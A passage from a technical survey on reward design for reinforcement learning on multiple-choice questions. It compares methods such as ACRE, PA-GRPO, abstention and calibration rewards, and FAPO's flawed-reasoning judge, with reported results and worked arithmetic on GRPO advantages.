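An ordinary shuffle also doesn't show whether a model prefers a letter or a position, because the last option is always D. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected. To separate the two preferences, a tester has to change the letters while keeping the options in order, or reorder the options while keeping each one's letter.

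### ACRE: the same reasoning with shuffled options

Huang and colleagues, whose audit of a video model found many wrong answers after sound reasoning, developed a method called Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning (ACRE). It adds a replay to GRPO:

1. The model sees a video or image and a question, writes its reasoning, and chooses an option.
2. A program shuffles the options.
3. The model gets the same video or image, the shuffled question and its earlier reasoning, and writes only a new answer.
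4. The program compares both choices with the key and adds a consistency reward to the usual one.

The best settings gave the rewards below. The last column assumes that a right first answer is worth 1 and leaves out the small rewards for format and length.

| First answer | Answer in the replay | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
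| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

A lucky first answer that fails the replay loses only 0.1, while a wrong first answer gains 0.9 if the same reasoning leads to the right option in the replay. These settings therefore reward sound reasoning that ended in the wrong letter much more than they penalize guessing. A blind guesser would average 35% of the maximum reward (0.71 out of 2), compared with 25% under an answer-only reward.

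Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from written reasoning on 9,200 questions, using either plain GRPO or ACRE. To measure consistency, they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer followed from the reasoning, and they used a replay to test whether the model chose the same option after the options were shuffled.

| Measure | Before | GRPO | ACRE |
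|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from reasoning, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Answer follows from reasoning, MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Same option in the replay, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Same option in the replay, VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Same option in the replay, TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy, average of three video benchmarks | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
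| Accuracy, average of two mathematics benchmarks | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

Plain GRPO weakened the link between reasoning and answer by a few points, and ACRE restored it. Human experts found the same pattern on MMVU (86% before GRPO, 82% with plain GRPO and 86% with ACRE), but they read only 50 responses per model, so the difference is only two responses. The replay results changed more, partly because ACRE trains the model on that test.

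#### Why a letter fails the replay

Suppose the reasoning about the pregnant patient ends with "the answer is D", and the shuffle moves nitrofurantoin to B and ceftriaxone to D. A model that copies the letter now chooses ceftriaxone, whereas it could still find the right drug if the reasoning named nitrofurantoin. Huang and colleagues blame such endings for the very low scores before reinforcement learning, since the written examples often closed with a letter. Some of those scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which is consistent with the model copying letters after the options have moved.

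The replay therefore tests whether the reasoning identifies an option by its content, not whether the reasons are good. "The best treatment is nitrofurantoin" passes without any argument, and so does the false claim that the drug cures kidney infections. A sound argument can fail because its last line gives only a letter. A model could improve its replay score a great deal just by learning to write out the name of its choice.

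#### Where the accuracy gain came from

Most of the 2.2-point average gain on video comes from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. The gains on TempCompass and VideoMME were 1.5 and 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to choose the reward settings, which probably inflated the gain there.

The model still reached 64.5% on MMVU when the reward for a single right answer was raised from 0.9 to 1, which removed the bonus for agreeing on the right option. Lowering that reward to 0.8 or 0.7 gave about 64%. So most of the improvement over plain GRPO didn't depend on the bonus, and the second chance for good reasoning may have mattered more.

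The replay takes little extra compute because the model writes only an answer the second time. In a smaller experiment with 4,600 video questions, it raised training time from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours (24%). ACRE also beat GRPO by 1.5 and 1.2 points on the two mathematics benchmarks in that experiment, although neither run had trained on mathematics in that stage.

### Rewarding agreement across several orders

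Asking the full question again tests more than a replay does, because the model has to reason from the start each time. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) adds a weighted reward for agreement across equivalent questions to the accuracy reward.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a bonus for consistent answers may have no effect if GRPO forms its groups in the usual way. It presents each yes/no question in several forms, samples four answers to each form, and adds a bonus for agreeing with the answers to the other forms. The four answers to one form make up a group, in which all right answers get the same total reward and all wrong answers get another. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gap between the two totals, so the advantages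 are the same as without the bonus. A variant puts all sixteen answers to a question in one group and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so always answering "yes" earns no bonus.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, also pool the answers. Their method, PA-GRPO, shows each four-option question in five orders (the four rotations and the reverse) and compares every rollout's reward with the average over all five.

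Pooling helps with a model that always answers A. In ordinary GRPO, all its rollouts for one ordering of the options get the same reward, so the group provides no training signal and the model keeps answering A. In the pooled group, answering A earns an above-average reward where A is right and a below-average one elsewhere, so the model starts to learn when A is wrong.

PA-GRPO gives a rollout +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It then adds 1 if the rollout chose the most common option across all the orders and subtracts 1 if it didn't. If two options tie for most common, every rollout loses 1. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested the trained models on all 24 orders of each question's options. Consistency in the table is the share of orders in which a model gives its most common choice, and accuracy is the average over all the orders.

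| Model and test | Consistency before | Consistency, GRPO | Consistency, PA-GRPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 40.0% | 55.6% | 57.2% | 29.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.2% | 63.2% | 72.4% | 40.4% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, TinyMMLU | 79.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 59.9% | 74.3% | 75.1% | 53.2% | 54.1% |
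| Qwen3-32B, TinyMMLU | 86.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 86.8% |

Ordinary GRPO already produced much of the rise in consistency, and PA-GRPO added between 0.4 and 9.2 points. Its accuracy gains over GRPO were mostly one or two points. The apparent gain of 16.6 points for Qwen3-8B on TinyMMLU depends on an accuracy figure of 56.6%, which can't be right. That model's most common choice was wrong on 24% of the questions, so wrong answers can account for at most 24 points of its 83.7% consistency. Right answers must account for at least the other 59.7 points, which is already more than 56.6%.

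PA-GRPO's Llama model still depended somewhat on the order of the options. On ARC, the school science questions, its answers were 95.6% consistent when only the letters changed and 91.9% consistent when only the order changed. On JudgeBench, which asks for the better of two responses, the figures were 79.0% and 45.5%, so order was the larger remaining problem.

### Pairing answers so that guesses fail

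On a question with two possible answers, a blind guesser gives the same answer twice half the time. *The Art of Interrogation* (Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues, 2026) presents a pairing rule that rewards guessers far less. It trains models without an answer key on true/false questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Mirroring the image reverses the right answer, while harmless cropping leaves it unchanged, so a program can determine whether two answers should match without knowing which is right.

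The model answers each of the two versions K times, and the program pairs the answers so that as few pairs as possible pass. Suppose the answers should differ, and the model answers "true" five times out of eight for the original image and three times for the mirrored one. The program can then make three pairs where both answers are "true" and three where both are "false", all of which fail. The answers in the remaining two pairs differ, so those pairs pass and the average reward is 0.25. Random pairing would give 0.53 on average.

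In general, the number of passing pairs is the difference between the two counts of "true". For a blind guesser, each count has a variance of K/4, so the difference has a variance of K/2 and an average size of about √(K/π). Dividing by K gives the expected reward:

E(reward) ≈ 1/√(πK)

This is about 0.20 for eight answers and 0.10 for 32, whereas random pairing gives a guesser 0.5 at any group size. A model that always answers correctly earns 1 under both rules.

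The rule helped less in training than this difference might suggest. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 76.8% on four tasks with the new pairing, 74.7% with random pairing, and 75.8% when each answer's reward was its average over all possible partners. The model scored 63.4% before training and 79.6% after training with the right answers.

Uscidda and colleagues tested the rule on true/false and numerical questions. It would be much stricter on questions with four options and two shuffled orders. No pair has to agree unless one option receives more than half of all the answers, so a model guessing blindly in groups of eight would earn less than 0.01. But a model that picks the right option in half its rollouts and spreads the rest over the wrong ones could also earn nothing, so the rule would suit questions that the model already answers fairly reliably.

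### Stable averages and unstable answers

In tests, shuffling the options often has almost no effect on accuracy. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, shuffled the options in six medical datasets for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.82 points. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, shuffled the options in medical questions for several versions of Qwen3-14B, some trained with GRPO, and the average change was less than one point for each version.

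Individual answers can be much less stable. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 600 questions, each with 20 options, about the purpose of bank customers' messages and the topics of newsgroup posts. Shuffling the options once changed 17.8% of the model's answers.

Both results can hold because changes to individual answers can cancel out in the score. A model might get 70 of 100 questions right before a shuffle changes 18 of its answers. If six go from right to wrong, six from wrong to right, and six from one wrong option to another, the score is still 70.

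The tests also differed in difficulty and method. The medical questions had far fewer options, and Qwen3-8B had to choose immediately, with its thinking mode off. On the bank messages, the share of changed answers rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with 20. Shuffling also changed answers more often when the model was unsure. It changed 38.0% of answers when the model, judging each option separately, gave none a probability of at least 0.9, compared with 11.6% otherwise.

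A preference for certain positions doesn't explain all of this. In another test, Huang, Teng and colleagues left the three most plausible options in place and rearranged only the other 17. This still changed 15.3% of the answers.

Written reasoning doesn't reliably fix position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' performance depended less on the position of the relevant document. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that when four small models were asked to explain their choices first, their position bias grew stronger or changed direction.

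For training, the individual answers matter more than the average, since GRPO rewards one question at a time. If a question's options appear in only one order, an unsure model may also get lucky and earn the reward because of where the right option is. A stable benchmark score can hide this.

Shuffling the options can also change a model's score. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) tested three models on questions that can have several right options, and all three did worse after the options were shuffled. Claude 3 Haiku's share of completely correct answers fell by 24 points.

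### Agreement on the wrong answer

A model can also be consistently wrong. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested eight models on video questions, some deliberately misleading, with the options in three random orders. The models were wrong in every order on 75% to 95% of the misleading questions. Rewarding agreement alone could strengthen such errors.

PA-GRPO's correctness reward only partly prevents this. If most rollouts choose the same wrong option, each of them gets −1 for the error and +1 for agreeing, while a rollout with the right answer gets +1 for being correct and −1 for disagreeing. Both total zero, so apart from small rewards for length and format, the right answer has no advantage. Doubling the weight on agreement, which Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tried, would give the common wrong answer a higher reward than the right one. Halving the weight would keep the right answer's reward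 higher. On GPQA, their Llama model's most common choice was right for only 33.2% of the questions, although the model gave that choice in 57.2% of the option orders.

ACRE's reward of 0.3 for repeating a wrong answer is safer because any right answer receives at least 0.9. Removing this reward lowered accuracy on MMVU from 65.6% to 64.3%, and raising it to 0.5 lowered it to 62.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small reward stabilises learning by encouraging coherent reasoning.

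Training without an answer key has no such protection. In a large group, the reward in *The Art of Interrogation* approaches the difference between the model's probabilities of answering "true" to the original image and to the mirrored one. Training therefore strengthens whichever answers the model already favors, and a model that gets both versions backwards every time earns the full reward. The method worked because the models were already right more often than wrong when training began.

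A faulty answer key can still be worse than none. When Uscidda and colleagues trained on all four tasks together, they reached 83.8% by rewarding consistency alone and 86.5% with correct labels, but only 82.6% with 20% of the labels reversed.

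## Changing how right, wrong and doubtful answers are scored

Exam boards often discourage guessing by changing the scoring rather than the questions. Under negative marking, a right answer to a question with n options earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1/(n−1), and a blank scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE among the exams that penalise errors or once did.

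With four options the penalty is 1/3, so a blind guess is worth 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average. A candidate who rules out two options and guesses between the rest still gains 1/3 of a point, however poor the grounds for ruling them out. Only a penalty of a full point makes that guess worthless:

| How the candidate answers | No penalty | Penalty of 1/3 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four options | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
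| Guesses among three | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| Guesses between two | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Reasons soundly, with 5% slips | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

### Why a penalty alone does nothing in GRPO

A developer might hope to stop a model from guessing by setting the reward for a wrong letter to −1/3. GRPO cancels the change. Suppose a share p of the group earns R and the rest earn W. The group average is W + p(R−W) and the standard deviation is (R−W)√(p(1−p)), so each success gets

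(1−p)(R−W) ÷ [(R−W)√(p(1−p))] = √((1−p)/p).

R and W cancel, so the advantage is the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on models that zoom into very large images, states the general rule that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change GRPO's advantages.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty makes every advantage a third larger, which acts much like a higher learning rate. Under either formula, the model still has no better option than guessing when it doesn't know the answer, because its rollout has to end in a letter and it can't leave the question blank as an exam candidate can.

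The penalty for wrong answers starts to matter once there is a third outcome. Suppose a group of eight responses has four right answers, three wrong ones and one with a broken layout, which scores −1. If wrong answers score 0, GRPO's advantages are +0.90 for right, −0.54 for wrong and −1.98 for the broken layout. If wrong answers score −1, the advantages are +1, −1 and −1. The penalty therefore nearly doubles the pressure against wrong answers and roughly halves the pressure to keep the layout.

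The Med-RLVR experiment had such a third outcome, and PPO doesn't standardise rewards within a group anyway, so a penalty could affect training there. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty slightly reduced accuracy and led the model to give more answers before any reasoning. It lowered the reward for errors without letting the model decline a question.

GRPO can also magnify a tiny difference in reward. According to *ViRA*, if eleven of twelve responses earn the same reward and the twelfth earns less, the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the difference. A wrong answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong gets only −1. Likewise, in a group with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", the abstention gets +2.65 whether it earned 0.01 points or a full point more than a wrong answer. The size of the abstention reward matters only when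 the group also contains a right answer.

### The argument that right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models make things up partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that give no credit for expressing doubt. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, an answer's expected score is its chance of being right. A guess therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

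*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument to question formats. A model needs some idea of the answer to gain from guessing on a free-form question, while a blind guess on a four-option question has an expected score of 0.25. This is consistent with the earlier result that a blind guess has an expected advantage of zero, because that calculation compared guesses only with other guesses. If some rollouts in the group abstain and score 0, the guesses score above the group average on average, and GRPO reinforces them.

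As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the test instructions and deducting t/(1−t) for an error. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the formula gives 3, though the paper prints 2.) The exam penalty of 1/3 corresponds to a target of 0.25, the success rate of blind guessing.

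*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied negative marking to 31 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks and explained the rule in the prompt. The models' ranking stayed close to their ranking by accuracy, and GPT-5 models rarely abstained. These results don't show that rescoring benchmarks would change little, because the penalty was too mild to test that. It only cancels the gain from blind guessing, so a model that does at least as well as chance never loses by answering. If all questions have the same number of options and a model always answers, its new score is just its accuracy on another scale.

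A harsher penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain too often when it is used as a training reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics and allowed it to abstain. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were right, so the average answer broke even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. No run with a lower penalty ended in collapse, which for this task means answering 20% of the test problems or fewer. When the penalty was far enough above 2.3, the model collapsed and declined many problems it had been able to solve before training.

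A confidence target of 0.9 would set the penalty at almost four times this model's break-even level, so the model could learn to abstain on most problems instead of learning which ones it can solve 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule for tests whose instructions state it, so the result doesn't refute their proposal, but a developer can't simply copy the rule into a reward.

### Rewards with an "I don't know" option

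Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions in free form. These are the results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B when it could consult retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if right, −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
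| +1, 0 and −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The reward with two values eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. The reward with three values halved errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy dropped further, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, and the model abstained on 15.4% and 33.7% of the questions, respectively. They prefer a reward of 0 because it gave the highest value of accuracy minus error rate. But that measure has the same weights as the reward, so this result is not surprising.

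None of this training used multiple-choice data. The closest test used comparison questions that name both candidates, such as which of two things is larger. With training, errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5% and right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. The percentages fit a set of just 103 questions, which would mean 41 errors before training and 17 after.

*TIAR* (2026) points out that rewarding right answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1 fixes the break-even point at a success rate of 50%. On a four-option question, this discourages blind guessing but makes a guess between two options worth as much as abstaining. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. The reward is still 0 when half the attempts succeed, so the break-even point stays at 50%, but the model has a stronger incentive to abstain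 below it and to answer above it.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) instead scores "I don't know" at −1 and an error at 0 on questions that have an answer. Abstaining earns a reward only on unanswerable questions. On ordinary exam questions, this scoring would favour guessing even more than a plain right-or-wrong reward.

#### A test on medical exam questions

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did train on multiple-choice questions. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option to MedMCQA, paid +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds half of one plus that reward, which gives the second column. The other columns list right, wrong and "I don't know", in per cent:

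| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Without the extra option, Granite started at 46.8% accuracy and Qwen at 67.5%. Granite stopped answering most questions once the break-even chance exceeded its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy stayed above the break-even chance in all four runs, and it kept answering most questions. This matches what Bottman and Oblomkov saw in mathematics, though the test had only about 100 questions.

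With a reward of 0.3, 82% of the answers Qwen gave were right, so it was choosing which questions to answer to some extent. But it also lost 19.5 points of right answers. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, which would be no loss, and checking the reasoning would have shown whether they were. With a reward of 0, Qwen skipped 16% of the questions and got only 67% of the rest right, no better than before training.

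Listing "I don't know" as an answer option also gave GRPO something to reinforce, since it can't reinforce a response that the model doesn't produce. On the medical questions, which listed the option, Granite chose it 6.6% of the time before training. On free-form mathematics, untrained Granite wrote "I don't know" in 0.03% of its responses, and after training it never did.

### Rewards for honest confidence

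A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard way to score forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it equals p². A model that guesses blindly among four options gets an average reward of 0.06 if it states 25% confidence and −0.5 if it states 100%. A lucky guess stated at 25% still gets 0.44, compared with almost 1 for a right answer stated at 95%.

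The logarithmic score would not work here. The honest guesser would average −0.31, but the model could score 0 by answering wrong on purpose and stating zero confidence. The Brier version avoids this because its average reward, p², is never negative.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 free-form questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, with nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, including the multiple-choice sets GPQA and CommonsenseQA, the error averaged 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its HotpotQA error to 0.34, so most of the improvement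 came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

A calibration reward gives less credit for a correct guess when the model reports low confidence in it. It does not penalise flawed reasoning when the model is confident and its answer is correct. The invented rollout about the pregnant patient, which includes the false claim that nitrofurantoin cures kidney infections, would earn nearly the full reward at 95% confidence because its answer letter is correct.

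### Lucky guesses in confidence training

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on confidence training with multiple-choice data, though it used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The researchers had a model answer each question many times, replaced its stated confidence with a better estimate, and trained a new model on the edited responses.

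One estimate is the share of the model's answers to that question that were right, which includes lucky guesses. The other comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before the answer and predicts whether it will be right. The team trained Qwen3-14B on 10,235 questions from MMLU, shuffled the options afresh for every sample, and tested each question with the right option once in each position:

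| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, MMLU | Calibration error, MMLU-Pro | Variation across option orders, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.085 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| Trained on share of right answers | 0.109 | 0.130 | 0.072 |
| Trained on probe | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.036 |

The original model's confidence was near 0.9 for almost every answer. Training on the share of right answers made calibration worse.

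Xi and colleagues rule out noise from lucky guesses as the explanation. The share of right answers had a typical error of 0.066 when compared with the model's true accuracy on each training question, while the probe's estimates had a typical error of 0.255. They think the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they reflect something already present in the model's internal state, whereas labels based on the share of right answers vary in ways that a model can only memorise question by question.

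Neither method caught firm misconceptions, where the model gave the same wrong answer in every order. All the confidence estimates for these answers stayed between 0.65 and 0.89.

### Giving less weight to questions the model can't solve

Schumann and Riezler leave the reward alone and change how much each question counts. They multiply the Dr. GRPO advantage by the probability that the question is solvable, the estimate described earlier:

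weighted advantage = P(solvable) × (reward − group average)

For eight rollouts on a four-option question, the advantage of a lone success drops from 0.88 to 0.26, and the highest advantage, 0.52, now goes to each success in a group with three. In standard GRPO, the developer has to apply the weight to the advantage, not the reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any scaling of right-or-wrong rewards that differs only between questions.

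The AQuA training described earlier, which used 32 rollouts per question, is the unweighted baseline:

| Test | Process accuracy, unweighted | Process accuracy, weighted | Answer accuracy, unweighted | Answer accuracy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 63.7% | 65.0% | 58.9% | 59.5% |
| MATH | 46.3% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| GSM8K | 71.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 78.2% |

The reasoning improved more than the answers did. On the task of guessing where a photo was taken, the weight raised process accuracy from 50.2% to 55.2%. The samples are small, so a single gain of two or three points could be chance, but a statistical test on all the datasets combined found a significant difference.

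The weighted model's responses also became less varied, and it was less likely to get at least one right answer in four attempts. Part of that loss may be harmless, because the measure counted right answers without checking the reasoning, and four random guesses among five options include a right one 59% of the time.

Losing rare successes that come from sound reasoning is more worrying. In the earlier case, a model reasons soundly in a tenth of its rollouts and picks a tempting distractor in the rest. On a four-option question it will get about 3 of 32 right, and the weight will be about 0.02, so the question almost disappears from training. If the model guesses blindly, it will get about 8 right, and the weight will be 0.55. The method can therefore keep about half the influence of pure guesswork while almost discarding a question that the model sometimes solves. Tempting distractors, which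 Guo and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would make such cases more common.

Schumann and Riezler note that some other researchers do the opposite and give extra weight to right answers on hard questions. Which approach is better depends on how often those answers rest on sound reasoning, and on AQuA they seldom did. The case for keeping rare successes is stronger on free-form questions, where luck produces far fewer right answers.

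## Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer

A success rate is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its right answers. A developer can check the reasoning in each rollout during training and adjust the reward based on the result. Another model can judge the steps, the model being trained can finish its own truncated reasoning several times, or a proof checker can verify a formal version of the argument.

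### A judge that looks for the first error

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, turn the judge from a measuring tool into part of the reward. The name stands for Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization. The judge has to read every rollout with a right answer, so a large model would be too slow, and the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the job:

1. Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered about 17,000 mathematics problems, and the team kept solutions with right answers.
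2. Qwen3-32B looked for the first wrong paragraph in each solution, three times over. The team kept a solution only if all three attempts agreed.
3. The small model learned to reproduce these verdicts through reinforcement learning. It sees the problem, the right answer and the numbered paragraphs of the solution, and returns the number of the first wrong paragraph, or −1 if it finds none.

The judge can also earn rewards by guessing during its training, because it chooses between only two verdicts, flawed or not flawed. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. To discourage guessing, a judge that correctly calls a solution flawed loses part of the reward if it points to the wrong place. If the first error in a ten-paragraph solution is in paragraph 3, the judge earns 1 for pointing to paragraph 3 and 0.5 for pointing to paragraph 8.

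Ding and colleagues tested judges on solutions from *ProcessBench* that had right answers and human verdicts:

| Judge | Flawed solutions caught | Objections that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 97.9% | 69.4% |
| The trained 4B judge | 91.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.8% | 85.1% |

The untrained judge caught nearly every error because it flagged problems so often, including trivial ones such as an unsimplified fraction. In training, each unjustified flag would penalise sound reasoning, and using this judge led to a weaker final model.

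#### A penalty that changes sign

In an ordinary training run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose steadily while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. When Ding and colleagues treated these false positives as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up clearly better on AIME 2024. They conclude that false positives help early on, when the model can hardly produce a sound solution, but later hold it back by reinforcing unreliable reasoning.

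Their reward is meant to keep the early benefit. A right answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. The group average is then the share of sound successes minus the share of wrong answers. A flawed success has a positive advantage as long as wrong answers outnumber sound successes, and a negative one after that. These are the advantages in two groups of eight:

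| Group and reward | Sound and right | Flawed but right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong: answer only | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| The same group: FAPO | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong: answer only | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| The same group: FAPO | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The evidence for the early benefit is thin, since it rests mainly on one comparison of learning curves. The team's own tuning also points towards harsher penalties. Without a penalty the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1. Deducting 2/3 of a point for flawed reasoning gave 34.6, deducting 1 gave 36.8, and deducting 4/3 gave 39.6. (The paper prints different deductions for two of these runs, but these are the values its formula gives.)

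The early benefit is even more doubtful for multiple-choice questions, because a rollout can reach the right letter by luck without containing any correct step for the model to learn from.

FAPO's penalty also has no effect on the questions where guessing is most common. If no rollout in a group reaches the right answer through sound reasoning, the only rewards are 0 for flawed successes and −1 for wrong answers. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so these have the same effect as 1 and 0, and a single lucky guess among eight rollouts still gets an advantage of +2.65. If flawed successes were scored as wrong answers, every rollout in that group would get the same reward, and the model would not change. This stricter rule seems better for hard multiple-choice questions, provided the judge seldom rejects sound reasoning.

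#### Results and cost

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. Qwen3-32B then judged the reasoning behind the right answers:

| Test | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share of right answers, answer only | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

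Accuracy also rose on two other mathematics sets and on a programming benchmark, and the average over all six went from 51.0% to 54.8%.

The multiple-choice test in this table is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which FAPO barely reduced false positives. Multiplying the columns gives the share of all answers that were right and soundly reasoned, which rose modestly from about 28% to 31%. The training contained only mathematics, so the judge never corrected the model on a multiple-choice science question. Ding and colleagues list multiple-choice tasks as future work.

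The judge added less than 20% to the training time. It wrote about 3,200 tokens per verdict, more than the average solution it read, but it could start as soon as a rollout finished, while the model was still writing others. Judging takes a smaller share of the training time for models that reason at length. When rollouts averaged 12,000 tokens, it took 10%.

Outside mathematics, the judge's limited knowledge is likely to be the main weakness. A judge can recalculate a sum, but to reject the invented argument about the pregnant patient's kidneys, it needs the fact that nitrofurantoin doesn't reach high levels in kidney tissue. The answer key doesn't supply that fact because it gives only the correct option, D.

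### Finishing the same reasoning eight times

If a chain of thought really leads to the answer, a model that picks it up near the end should usually arrive there. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, built this test into GRPO. Nobody has to judge the steps:

1. The model writes its rollouts as usual.
2. A program keeps the first 90% of each chain of thought and discards the rest, including the answer.
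3. The model finishes each truncated chain eight times.
4. The average score of the eight new answers replaces the original reward.
5. If a rollout now has a positive advantage although its own answer was wrong, one of its successful continuations takes its place in the training data.

The team first applied the test to rollouts from two models with 30 billion parameters. On hard mathematics problems, continuations of short correct rollouts succeeded 74% of the time on average. A continuation can also spoil good reasoning in the last tenth, so the 26% failure rate is not the rate of lucky guesses. But continuations failed more often for shorter rollouts, which is a warning for developers who reward brevity. Many incorrect rollouts also contained promising reasoning, which ordinary GRPO would have suppressed.

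These are the results on AIME 2026 and on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The models trained on mathematics problems for the first test and on programming problems for the second:

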